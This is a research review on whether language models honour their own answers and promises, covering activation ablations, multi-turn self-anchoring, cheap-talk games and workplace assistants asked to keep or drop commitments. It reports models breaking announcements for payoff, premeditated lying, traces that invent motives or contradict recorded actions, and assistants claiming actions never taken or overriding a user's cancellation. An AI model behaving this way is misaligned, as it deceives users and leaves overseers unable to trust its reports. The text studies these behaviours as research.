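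### What else the ablation changes

Removing the direction at every token sometimes seriously damaged the model. In Gemma-2-27B, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose 15-fold, and accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell by 23 points. Most of the damage came from removing the direction at the first token of the text. Many models direct a large share of their attention to that token regardless of what it is, and have some very large activations there. Removing the direction at every token except the first avoided most of the damage and still removed the coupling.

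| Model | Rise in perplexity, every token edited | Rise in perplexity, first token spared | Coupling left, first token spared | Standalone answers unchanged, first token spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1,440% | 10% | 0% | 94% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86% | 0.3% | 13% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81% | 0.2% | 14% | 95% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 1.3% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.8% | 0.2% | 4% | 94% |

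The last column gives the share of questions that the model answered the same way with and without the ablation when it had given no earlier answer. It was at least 90% in 16 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, so the ablation usually leaves the ability to answer yes or no intact. But Qwen3-1.7B changed 40% of its answers and Qwen3-4B changed 34%. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a model's general disposition to say yes or no. Armstrong did not test the ablation on tasks that need consistency across turns, where removing the coupling could do harm.

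### The heads that read it

To see which attention heads pass on the first answer, Armstrong copied the outputs of selected heads from the "Yes" conversation into the "No" conversation. In the three smallest instruction-tuned models, the ten most important heads reproduced at least 100% of the coupling, and up to 144%. The figure can exceed 100% because other heads reduce the coupling. At 7–9 billion parameters, ten heads typically carried 41–79%, and at 70–72 billion only 28–40%. Ten random heads never carried more than 10%. Large models therefore don't seem to have a small set of heads that someone could monitor or switch off.

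The effect of the direction also depends on the question that comes next. Armstrong added a fixed step along it towards "Yes" and recorded how the second answer changed. In the base version of Mistral-7B, the step didn't make a second "Yes" less likely on average for any question. In the instruction-tuned version, it made a second "Yes" less likely on average for 49% of questions.

Changing only the system prompt reversed the behaviour of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The model had a positive coupling on 12% of pairs when prompted as a survey respondent and on 81% of the same pairs when prompted as a helpful assistant. The heads that carried the effect in the survey pushed against it under the assistant prompt. Logical relations between the questions can't explain the reversal, because the questions were the same. The model's role apparently determined how its earlier "Yes" affected its later answer,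 which fits the character account better than a fixed rule about standing by one's answers.

### A record of "Yes"

Armstrong never compares the model's own answer with the same answer from a user. Li and colleagues made that kind of comparison for the self-index by putting identical text under different role labels. Armstrong also inserted all the first answers into the assistant's turn, so the models hadn't generated any of them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gives reason to expect that the source matters, since it reports that most models miss errors in their own output that they catch when someone else presents them. Yet adding a word like "But" or "However" often got the models to correct themselves, which would be strange if they were treating their earlier answers as binding.

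The direction is also unlikely to mark an answer as the model's own, because of how Armstrong computes it. If assistant messages add a self-index to the residual stream, they do so whether they say "Yes" or "No", so subtracting one case from the other removes any part of the index that doesn't depend on the answer.

What remains is mainly the most general part of the answer's content. When Armstrong split each question's difference into the shared direction and a remainder specific to that question, the remainder carried at most 16% of the coupling. So the pull comes mostly from a signal that the model said "Yes", with little information about what the "Yes" referred to. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "answer-polarity" axis in paired examples meant to capture personality traits. That axis came from the examples' format and had nothing to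 do with the traits, whereas Armstrong's subtraction is designed to find such an axis.

The direction is closer to a record of the last answer than to a "consistency signal." Later computation uses this record differently depending on the next question and the assigned role. The direction doesn't encode agreement either, because the same step along it can make the next answer agree or disagree.

### When the model answers too early

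Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, studied cases where the model's earlier answer misleads it. They used maths problems, which, unlike survey questions, have correct answers, and gave them to Qwen3-8B one piece per turn. In one problem from their training data, the user first asks how many laps Ben has finished. The user then explains that Ben planned to swim 30 laps a day for 10 days, and finally that he strained his leg after 3 days and had to stop. A model that answers after the second message might say 300, when the right answer is 90.

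The model solved 90.2% of problems when it saw the whole problem at once, and 87.4% when the problem was split into pieces but sent in one message. When the pieces were spread over several turns, it solved only 65.9%. Its early replies caused much of the loss. When the researchers replaced them with filler of equal length, such as "Received. Acknowledged. Noted.", accuracy rose to 80.6%. Huang and colleagues also recovered part of the lost accuracy on this kind of problem by omitting the assistant's earlier replies.

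Lin and colleagues summarise where the model's attention goes with the self-anchor attention ratio:

SAAR = log [(A_user + ε) / (A_self + ε)].

A_user is the average attention from the final answer to each token of the user's facts. A_self is the same average for the model's earlier guesses and premature conclusions, and ε is a small constant. The untrained model had a ratio of 1.45. With natural logarithms, its attention per token was about 4.3 times as high for the user's facts as for its own guesses, but the guesses still misled it.

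This is one reason to take seriously the researchers' caution that the ratio is descriptive and doesn't causally explain the model's reasoning. They add that the user supplies all the relevant facts in these conversations, so the ratio may be high because the model attends to relevant information, not because it prefers the user over the assistant.

### Masking the earlier answer

Intervening on the earlier replies gives more direct evidence. Lin and colleagues measured how strongly the model preferred the right answer to its own earlier wrong one,

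m = log p(right answer) − log p(earlier wrong answer),

averaging the log-probabilities over each answer's tokens. They then masked the passages in which the model had committed itself to the wrong answer. In 324 of 537 cases, the model had originally favoured the wrong answer or been indifferent. Masking raised m by 0.861 on average in these cases, but by only 0.005 in the other 213.

Suppose the swimming problem gives −1.5 for 90 and −0.9 for 300. With the earlier "300" visible, m is −0.6, so the right answer is about 0.55 times as probable per token as the wrong one. If masking has the average effect, m becomes

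−0.6 + 0.861 = 0.261,

and the right answer is now about 1.3 times as probable. The preference has flipped. Had m started at −2, it would have risen only to about −1.14, and the model would still prefer 300.

Some of the contrast between the two groups may come from how the researchers sorted the cases. They sorted by the margin before masking, and unusually low margins tend to rise after almost any change to the text. But the same effect would also have lowered the other group's margins, which hardly moved.

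Masking removes the numeral 300 along with any record that the model had endorsed it, so we can't tell from the result whether the model copied the answer or treated it as evidence, let alone whether it treated it as binding. The researchers also compared speakers by showing the model a complete problem with a wrong answer, usually one more than the right answer. Accuracy fell to 33.0% when the wrong answer appeared as the assistant's earlier solution and to 63.1% when it appeared as a hint from the user. Lin and colleagues warn that the two versions differ in more than the speaker. The user told the model to use the number only if it was "at all consistent with the problem", while the assistant's version presented it as the result of a checked calculation.

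They also trained the model to rely less on its early replies. The trained copy read each problem in pieces and learned to match the predictions of an unmodified copy that read the whole problem at once. Its accuracy on the divided problems rose to 82.5%. The trained model could still use its earlier replies. It also scored 82.5% on a test where it had to invent a number, remember it, and add it to the final answer several turns later. So a model can keep access to what it said while giving less weight to its unsupported guesses. A supervisor would have to check that such training doesn't also weaken the influence of promises the model should keep.

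### A direction for keeping answers

A direction that separates keeping an answer from abandoning it would come closer to a commitment state than one that separates "Yes" from "No". Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, computed such a direction from correct answers that models kept or gave up after the user objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Steering Qwen3-4B along it cut the share of correct answers the model abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%.

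This loss of self-correction is consistent with binding, because a binding answer would hold whether it was right or wrong. But the direction might simply make the model resist change. Ruling that out would require showing that the direction holds the model to its own answer while leaving it free to reject the same answer from someone else. The effect was also weak in Qwen3-8B and no better than a random direction in OLMo-2-7B, and in Qwen3-4B Lee tested it only when the model had to answer without reasoning. When models could reason at length, the signal that distinguished the wrong answers they kept from those they corrected no longer helped predict which right answers they would abandon.

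Armstrong's direction therefore meets only one part of the definition of a commitment state, the part about later behaviour. It changes what the model says next, but nothing links that change to authorship or to an undertaking. Researchers could use the same subtraction to look for an undertaking if the two answers differed in force but not in content, such as "Yes, and I'll stand by that" and "Yes, but I may change my mind".

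## Whether models keep public promises in games

A model loses nothing by repeating a survey answer, so Armstrong's experiments can't show whether it would stick to a statement when it had a good reason to abandon it. Games with known payoffs provide such a reason and make its size measurable. Economists call announcements cheap talk if making them doesn't directly affect payoffs and the rules don't enforce them. A player who cares only about its payoff will keep such an announcement when keeping it brings a higher payoff, so the informative cases are those where breaking it brings a higher one.

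### The price of keeping an announcement

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-shot games with three to five players. Every player has announced an action, and all players then choose their real actions in private. An action that differs from the announcement is commitment breaking, which the paper calls lying. Player i's incentive to break its announcement is

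Γᵢ = maxₐ uᵢ(a, others' announcements) − uᵢ(own announcement, others' announcements),

where uᵢ is the player's payoff. The first term is the most it could earn with a free choice, and the second is what it earns by keeping its word. Both assume that everyone else does what they announced.

One of the six is a public-goods game much like the token game. Each player has 5 tokens, and the game multiplies the pot by 1.5 and splits it equally. Suppose five players each promise to contribute 3 tokens. If all keep their promises, each has 2 tokens left and receives 1.5 × 15 / 5 = 4.5, for a total of 6.5. If one contributes nothing while the others keep their promises, that player keeps 5 and receives 1.5 × 12 / 5 = 3.6, for a total of 8.6. The difference, Γ, is 2.1, or 0.7 for each promised token.

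The researchers sort deviations by their effect on the player and on the group. Most of the examples below come from a three-player fishing game in which the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing if the total catch exceeds 9.

| Kind of deviation | Player's payoff | Group's outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | No worse | Others announce 4 each; the player catches 1, not the announced 2, and saves the lake |
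| Selfish | Rises | Worse | The player contributes 0 tokens after announcing 3 |
| Altruistic | Doesn't rise | Better | Others announce 4 each; the player catches 0, not the announced 2 |
| Sabotaging | Doesn't rise | No better | All announce 3; the player catches 4 and the lake collapses |

The win-win case is an odd sort of broken promise, since everyone who heard the announcement would want the player to break it.

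On average, models broke 56.6% of their announcements. They made a win-win deviation in 72.9% of the cases that allowed one, a selfish deviation in 38.4%, an altruistic one in 27.7% and a sabotaging one in 19.3%. Win-win and selfish opportunities mostly arise in different games, so the gap between those two rates may come from the games themselves rather than from reluctance to hurt the group.

### How often would a model break a promise it ignored?

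The 56.6% rate of broken announcements is hard to interpret without a baseline. The researchers paired every possible announcement by the model with every situation the others' announcements could create. A model that ignored its own announcement would therefore break it half the time in the three games with two options, and five times in six in the three games with options from 0 to 5. The average across the six games would be 66.7%, only about ten points above the observed rate.

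GPT-5-mini broke its announcements at almost exactly this baseline rate, 50% of the time in each two-option game and 83% in each of the others, at every group size. Its announcements apparently had no effect on its actions. At the other extreme, Qwen3-30B broke 29.4% of its announcements overall and none in the public-goods game. This could mean that it treated its announcements as binding, but copying the announced number from the prompt would produce the same result.

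In the El Farol game, players benefit from going to a bar only if fewer than half of them go. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what it announced every time in groups of three and four. If it had ignored its announcements, it would have contradicted them 50% of the time, so they must have influenced its choices even though it never kept them. In half of these scenarios, switching helped neither Claude nor the group.

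### An announcement the model never made

The researchers assigned all of these announcements instead of letting the models choose them, so that every model would face the same opportunities. They wrote each one in the user's message as "You publicly announced", followed by the action. The sentence wasn't labelled as the assistant's, and no other player had relied on it. The researchers also told the model in the rules that its goal was to maximise its payout.

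Shi and colleagues measured how models treat a report that they had announced something, but didn't test statements the models chose to make. They argue that models which break these assigned commitments would probably break their own as well. The evidence on self-commitment gives some reason to doubt this, because Gemma's tendency to stick with an answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model.

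To check whether models noticed the mismatch, the researchers also had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements on a five-level scale. The shares below combine the paper's counts for all nine models.

| Level | What the reasoning contains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No mention of the announcement | 49.6% |
| 2 | Mentions it, but not that the action differs | 4.3% |
| 3 | Acknowledges the change in neutral words, such as "reconsidering" | 29.8% |
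| 4 | Uses words such as "lie", "betray" or "break promise" | 4.7% |
| 5 | Reasons about privacy, strategy or whether others will deviate | 11.5% |

The paper concludes that most promise-breaking happens without verbalised awareness, which is true only if level 2 counts as unaware. Models also vary widely around the average. GPT-5-mini didn't mention the announcement in 83% of its traces, which fits its tendency to ignore it, compared with 19% for Qwen3-235B.

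If a trace doesn't mention the announcement, that is only weak evidence that the model did not represent it. The prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", and some companies filter the reasoning they release. Statements in the traces can also be unreliable. In one published example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained that it had announced a catch of 0 "to encourage others to catch more". The researchers had chosen that announcement, so the model was inventing a motive for it, much as Claude models invented reasons for the word "bread". In another example, Qwen3-30B wrote that catching more than 0 would violate its promise and concluded that 0 was best, but its recorded action was 5.

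### Plan, announce, act

In a second study, the agents wrote their own announcements. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in groups of five for ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, an agent first wrote a private plan with its intended action. The agents then made their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, before choosing their actions. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated their trust in each of the other players. Those ratings were included in the next round's planning prompt.

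The private plan lets the researchers ask whether an agent already intended to break its announcement when it made it. They define the premeditation rate as

PR = (broken announcements that differed from the plan) / (all broken announcements).

If agents break 40 announcements, and 30 of those had differed from the plan, PR is 75%. The paper says a deviation counts as premeditated only if the action follows the plan, but the formula doesn't require this. Under the formula, the deviation of an agent that planned to give 0, announced 5 and gave 2 would still count as premeditated. This can't happen in games with two options.

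The table gives the share of announcements broken in groups made up of a single model, with the premeditated share of those in brackets.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 96.7% (100%) | 98.4% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) |
| El Farol bar | 49.3% (32%) | 98.6% (100%) | 36.6% (74%) |
| Fishing | 74.2% (54%) | 10.1% (28%) | 53.8% (89%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29.2% (4%) | 65.7% (87%) | 61.9% (44%) |
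| Public goods | 25.5% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) | 19.8% (92%) |
| Weakest link | 15.3% (76%) | 25.0% (75%) | 0% (none broken) |

The rates run from 0% for Claude to 98.6% for Llama, though the paper mistakenly attributes the whole range to a single model. Each model's rate still varied by more than 60 points from game to game, so none of them has a fixed level of honesty.

The highest and lowest rates of promise-keeping can both be misleading. In the weakest-link game, a player earns three times the group's lowest effort minus twice its own. The Claude agents kept their promises perfectly, but they had no incentive to break them. They all chose the maximum effort of 5 and earned 5 each, and a player who dropped to 4 would have earned only 4. In the El Farol game, Llama's agents kept saying they would go to the bar and then stayed home, which pays zero. Their average payoff was almost exactly that.

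Llama's behaviour in the diner's dilemma shows that a model can break an announcement without breaking a promise. In this game, five diners split the bill equally. A cheap dish gives 5 units of enjoyment and costs 2, and an expensive one gives 10 and costs 8. If everyone orders cheap they earn 3 each, and if everyone orders expensive they earn 2 each. One diner who orders expensive while the rest order cheap earns 6.8 and leaves the others with 1.8 each. Llama's agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. By Searle's conditions the announcement was not a promise, because nobody at the table wanted Llama to order the expensive dish.

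GPT-5.2 broke its announcements almost as often in this game, but its agents all announced the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one, which is much closer to a false promise.

High premeditation rates also need careful interpretation. The planning prompt asked agents what they would do and, separately, what they would announce, which may have suggested that the two could differ. The prompt for the final action then showed the agent both its plan and its announcement. An agent that followed its plan and broke its word was therefore still acting consistently with something it had written earlier. A general tendency to follow earlier statements can't explain why it chose the private plan over the public announcement.

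The main exception is GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, a game in which everyone loses 5 unless at least one player volunteers, and a player who lets someone else volunteer earns 1 more than the volunteer. Only about 4% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements differed from its plan. When it broke an announcement, it usually seems to have announced what it planned and then acted differently after hearing the others.

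### Changing the words or changing the deeds

Some rates of broken announcements barely changed over ten rounds. GPT-5.2 stayed at 90–100% in the diner's dilemma, and Llama stayed at 83–91% in the public-goods game. In the volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% in the first round to 33% in the last. Other rates fell quickly. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the diner's dilemma and only 6% in the second, though its rate later rose to between 12% and 28%.

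The payoffs stayed at about 2.00 in every round, which means that Claude's agents kept ordering the expensive dish. They had learned only to stop announcing that they would order the cheap one.

The public-goods game allows a more precise check. If players contribute an average of c tokens, they earn an average of

(5 − c) + 1.5c = 5 + 0.5c.

GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the first round and 5% in the last, when its average payoff was 5.03. Its agents were then contributing only about 0.06 tokens each, so they too had mostly changed their announcements to match their actions. Claude's rate fell from 100% to 8%, but its average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, which corresponds to contributions rising from zero to about 2.1 tokens per agent. Claude had begun to keep its announcements even when contributing reduced an agent's own payoff in that round.

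That is the study's best evidence that agents keep promises that put them at a disadvantage, but concern for reputation could explain it. The next planning prompt included the agents' trust scores for one another, so keeping a promise might bring an agent larger contributions later. If the agents treated their promises as binding, they should also keep them when nobody will find out.

### Binding for some models, cheap talk for others

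Shi and colleagues also mixed models within a group, and report that some models treat announcements as binding and others do not. When one Llama agent announced first in the diner's dilemma among four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82 per round and they earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. The researchers attribute this gap to Llama believing the others' announcements and cooperating, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated announcements as non-binding. Groups that mixed only GPT-5.2 and Claude had no such gap. Both models ordered the expensive dish throughout and were announcing it honestly by the fourth round.

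The payoff gap is real, but the paper's other figures fit this explanation poorly. Llama's order matched a Claude agent's announcement only 55% of the time, little better than chance with two options, while Claude's orders matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time. When two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, Llama earned 2.85 more than GPT-5.2, reversing the reported gap. When Llama played only with copies of itself, its agents neither kept their own announcements nor matched each other's. A simpler possibility is that Llama often orders the cheap dish regardless of the announcements. The payoffs imply that it ordered the cheap dish in about half of its rounds with Claude.

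Even if correct, the finding concerns how a model interprets other players' announcements. A model could rely on those announcements without treating its own as binding, as Llama's record suggests.

### Promises that models usually keep

Other studies of promises that agents chose to make found that agents broke them much less often. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), Gemma 3 12B played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. An agent told only to maximise its payoff broke 1.1% of its pledges to cooperate, while one told to deceive broke 84%. Both agents used the same weights and played the same game, so the difference came from the assigned character. In a contribution game, *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) found that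 Qwen broke 13.3% of its 143 explicit promises, such as a promise to contribute 15 tokens. Grok cooperated only 16% of the time but almost never deceived anyone.

Low rates like these don't show that the promise had any effect, since the agent may have only announced what it was going to do anyway. The names of the actions may also matter. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models cooperated almost every time when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but that their play became mixed when the same options were called "Circle" and "Square". An agent that pledges to "cooperate" and then does so may partly be responding to the word.

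Apologies are another kind of cheap talk, since they often imply that the speaker will behave better. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, told newer models how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had gone, let them apologise, and then asked for their next move. After defecting against a cooperative partner, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised and then cooperated 96% and 99% of the time. Mistral Large 3 cooperated only 48% of the time after such an apology. When both players had defected, it cooperated 49% of the time after apologising and 94% of the time when it hadn't. The models chose when to apologise, so these figures don't show that apologising changed their next moves, but Mistral's apologies would have been a poor guide to what it did next.

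### Overridden or never there

A model that breaks a promise may have represented it as a commitment but given the payoff more weight. Alternatively, it may have stored the promise as one more fact about the game, or not used it at all. Inability explains some of the broken promises to users that Tang and colleagues describe, but it doesn't explain the broken promises in these games.

Even if a model sometimes overrides a commitment, the commitment should make it require a larger gain before it breaks its word. In the public-goods game, Γ grows with every token promised, so the existing data could show whether models keep small promises more often than large ones, but Shi and colleagues group their results by the kind of deviation, not the size of Γ. Such an effect is unlikely in GPT-5-mini, whose announcements had no visible influence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is harder to classify. In one trace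 it acknowledged having announced 0 but noted that "there's no enforcement mechanism" and caught 5. It clearly represented the announcement, but we can't tell from the trace whether it treated the announcement as something owed.

Work on payoffs shows that information can be present in a model but have little influence on its choices. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, studied 144 two-player games without announcements. The base and instruction-tuned versions of a Qwen2.5 model made the same choice in 555 of 576 cases. A probe identified which action the payoffs favoured about equally well in both versions, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.87. But the strength of this signal predicted choices beyond what the payoffs themselves predicted only in the tuned version. Steering along the signal still shifted the base version's preferences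 in games where one action was always better. The base version therefore had the information but made little use of it, and the same could be true of a promise in a model that breaks it.

Little work has probed models for the promise itself. Tirapongprasert and colleagues trained a probe on an agent they had told to deceive, using 1,261 rounds in which it had pledged to cooperate. Because their game randomly reversed a tenth of all moves, they could compare rounds where the agent chose to defect with 25 where it chose to cooperate but the game reversed its move. The probe separated the two perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, while a classifier that read the agent's message scored 0.65.

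But they took the activations from the token where the agent declares its move, and the two groups differ in that word, so Han and colleagues' objection applies in full. The probe could score 1.00 even if the pledge had left no trace in the activations. A probe at the end of the pledge, before the agent begins to decide, would be more informative.

No published study appears to have patched, steered or ablated a model's representation of its own promise in a game like these. The closest is *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), in which pairs of small models exchanged messages before each round of a repeated game. The messages cut how often agents changed their action from 63.8% to 18.9% of rounds. In two of the models, the researchers found a direction that separated messages about mutual benefit from messages about putting oneself first.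 When they removed this direction from the activations during each choice in the prisoner's dilemma, the agents changed their actions more often. The content of the messages therefore affects play through the activations. But how often agents change their actions doesn't show whether they keep their promises, because an agent that promises to cooperate and defects in every round never changes its action.

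## Whether models keep promises to users and know who can release them

In the games, a model could often earn more by breaking its promise, but an office assistant that has promised Alice to book a room gains nothing by leaving it unbooked. The promise is owed to Alice, so she can cancel it and a colleague can't, even if they both write "don't book the room". A model that only tends to match its actions to its words would be expected to treat the two messages the same way.

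### One promise and several people who try to cancel it

In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated workplace chat to test whether models keep promises and know who can release them. They use "standing" to mean the power to cancel a promise. The creditor (the person the promise is owed to) has standing, as does anyone the creditor names to decide or the operator's policy authorises. Rank alone doesn't give standing, so a manager may lack it over a promise made to someone on their team.

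In a typical episode, Alice asks the assistant to book a room once an agenda is final. The assistant's promise is prefilled and identical in every version. Its system prompt lists everyone's title and manager. Other staff chat and ask the assistant small questions. Then someone cancels the request, and after either one or twenty more steps, a bot announces that the agenda is final. The assistant can book the room, check whether it's free, message people, or wait.

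The cancellation may come from Alice, a colleague she has put in charge of the request, another colleague, her manager or a bot. It may be direct, a hint or a second-hand report that Alice has changed her mind. The model can make two opposite errors. An unauthorised release is dropping the promise on the word of someone without the authority to cancel it, and an override is carrying out the promise after Alice or her delegate has cancelled it. The researchers measure both because a model could avoid either error entirely by always keeping its promises or always dropping them.

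The table shows how often six models carried out the promise after a direct cancellation, when the operator had set no policy on who could cancel.

| Model | Nobody cancels | Alice cancels | A colleague cancels | Her manager cancels | A bot cancels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 39% | 33% | 36% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92% | 69% | 75% | 75% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 92% | 39% | 56% | 42% | 86% |
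| Qwen3.8-27B | 69% | 0% | 11% | 3% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 64% | 8% | 33% | 14% | 47% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 83% | 0% | 17% | 0% | 83% |

Llama usually did not keep the promise, whoever spoke. Qwen3.5-9B usually carried it out even after Alice had cancelled it. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol never carried it out after Alice cancelled, but when a colleague told them to drop it, they did so in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively. The two Qwen models made different errors, but they differ in release and software as well as size.

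Only Alice can release the model from its promise, so the important comparison is between her and the colleague. The rates for the two differ by at most 25 percentage points in any model, and by 17 in GPT-6.1 Sol. Sol distinguished them better when the message was only a hint. It always dropped the promise after Alice's hint, but after a colleague's hint it asked Alice in 92% of runs. Rank still mattered, because Sol dropped the promise in 86% of runs after a hint from the manager.

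A colleague could also revive a promise Alice had cancelled. When one wrote "go ahead with it after all", every model except Sol did so in 67–100% of runs. Qwen3.5-9B usually acted at once, without waiting for the agenda. This suggests it took the message as a new order rather than returning to its promise to Alice, which included that condition.

It's debatable whether obeying a colleague is a mistake here. Nobody had told the models who could cancel, and an assistant shared by a team might reasonably assume that a colleague who cancels a booking speaks for the others. The researchers accept this for managers, and count the manager's direct and implicit cancellations as right or wrong only when there is a policy.

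### A rule or a record

They therefore repeated the episodes with a one-paragraph policy that only the requester, or someone the requester names, may cancel, and that the assistant should check any other cancellation with the requester. With this policy, Qwen3.8-27B kept the promise in 75% of runs after a colleague cancelled directly, and Sol kept it in 83%. Both still dropped it whenever Alice cancelled directly. Sol's remaining failures probably come from a faulty task in which Sol asks Alice for a missing text and her scripted reply doesn't supply it. Both models can evidently keep track of whose request it was, but they often didn't act on that without a stated rule.

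A model that follows the policy may be obeying the operator, though, rather than treating the promise as owed to Alice. The researchers also tried a general principle, "A promise belongs to the person you made it to," followed by a sentence on who may release it. This is closer to a reminder than an order. The principle cut unauthorised release from 64% to 37% in Qwen3.8-27B and from 28% to 7% in Sol.

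The principle had little effect on the smaller models' overrides. To find out what those models were missing, Wei and colleagues gave them a record of the promise at every turn. One version listed the promise and the person it was owed to, and another also noted when someone entitled to cancel the promise had done so. Each cell below gives the override rate followed by the rate of unauthorised release, both without the policy.

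| Added to the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B | GPT-6 Luna | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% / 18% | 53% / 19% | 21% / 58% | 4% / 64% |
| The principle | 72% / 15% | 46% / 13% | 33% / 55% | 6% / 37% |
| Record of whom the promise is owed to | 63% / 19% | 74% / 3% | 37% / 19% | 9% / 10% |
| The same record, with cancellations | 24% / 19% | 32% / 3% | 3% / 10% | 0% / 10% |

The record of ownership made Gemma and Luna override more often. It still listed an open commitment to Alice after she had cancelled, and the models followed the record rather than what she had said in the chat. Adding the cancellation to the record reduced overrides sharply in all four models, though not in Llama.

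The models that overrode Alice didn't dispute her right to cancel. In one run, the assistant replied, "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday," and then booked Maple when the agenda was final. That reply was also a statement about its future conduct, so the assistant followed an older statement over its latest one. One possible reason is that the bot's announcement matches the condition in the original promise, while the cancellation never mentions the agenda. The lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found in models reading stories depend on this kind of match between later and earlier text. But Wei and colleagues didn't examine activations, so this explanation is only a guess.

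Letting a model reason before it acted reduced overrides from 67% to 33% in Qwen3.5-9B and from 53% to 9% in Gemma. Without the policy, reasoning also made both models more likely to drop a promise when someone with no authority to cancel it told them to. These unauthorised releases rose from 9% to 23% in Qwen3.5-9B and from 11% to 46% in Gemma, after subtracting how often each model dropped a promise nobody had cancelled. Reasoning seems to have helped the models remember that someone had cancelled, but not check whether that person had the authority to.

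The researchers also wrote the entry for the original promise and let the models keep the rest of the record. Overrides fell to 6% in Qwen3.5-9B, 4% in Gemma and zero in Luna. But without the policy, the five models in this test recorded 42–85% of the invalid cancellations as valid. Their records made them follow the wrong person more consistently. Luna handled 83% of episodes entirely correctly with both the policy and its own record, compared with 49% with the policy alone.

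If these models have a commitment state, it doesn't reliably change when the person owed the promise cancels it. The cancellation was already in the context, but adding a line that repeated it made a large difference. The smaller models may never have stored the release in a usable form, or they may have stored it but not used it when the agenda was final.

### Remembering to act

A model can also remember a promise and still fail to act on it. Psychologists use the term prospective memory for carrying out an intention at the right later moment, as opposed to recalling it when asked. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to share some slides once they have been approved. A later discussion of revisions may remind the agent of the request, but it's too early to send the slides. When the approval arrives,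 the agent has to send them without anyone repeating the request.

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested recall and action in the same conversations. For example, a user mentions that their cello is in the trunk, talks about other things, and later says they have arrived, at which point the model should remind them about the cello. Leading models answered direct questions about such details correctly about 98% of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. Without a direct question, they did worse as the conversation grew. GPT-4.1 gave the needed reminder in 73% of cases in short conversations and in 51% at 40,000 tokens. An agent may therefore be able to say what it promised when asked, but still fail to do it at the right time.

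GPT-5.2 did much better with high reasoning effort, catching 98% of the risks in short conversations. But when the user had already dealt with the risk, it correctly stayed silent only 44% of the time. This resembles override, since the model acted on a concern that no longer applied. However, the models hadn't promised anything in these tests, and the users hadn't asked for reminders.

Keeping track of whether an intention is still open helps here too. In Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*'s simulated week, agents had to carry out tasks at the right time, including some that the user had cancelled or rescheduled. The score, F1, penalises both missed tasks and unwanted actions:

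F1 = 2 × correct actions / (2 × correct actions + unwanted actions + missed tasks).

An agent that does 8 of 10 due tasks but takes 4 unwanted actions scores 16/22, or about 73%. The best of the original set-ups averaged 65.1%. In *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, Zhao and Wu (2026) then stored each intention with its trigger, its action and a status of pending, done or cancelled. This raised DeepSeek-Chat's score from 67.7% to 82.9%, whereas six memory systems built for recalling past information all lowered its score.

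### Promises the agent has no way to keep

Tang and colleagues call a promise an empty commitment if the agent has no tool that can fulfill it, can't run at the promised time, or would have to rely on another person it can't direct.

To count such promises, the researchers gave models 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." A second model extracted every promise from the replies without knowing which tools the assistant had. Fixed rules then checked each promise against those tools, and a model decided only the unclear cases. The researchers also counted replies that claimed to have set a reminder when no tool had done so, and promises that the assistant could have kept but took no action to keep.

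Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of their replies when they had no tools and no information about when they would run. Most of these failures were empty promises, and 8.7% of all replies claimed an action that had never happened. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of its replies, but it also judged the replies. The 45.9% figure is probably too high, because human labellers disagreed with many of the failures the system flagged. Tang and colleagues put the rate at 31.5% or more after allowing for all such disagreements and adding nothing for failures the system missed.

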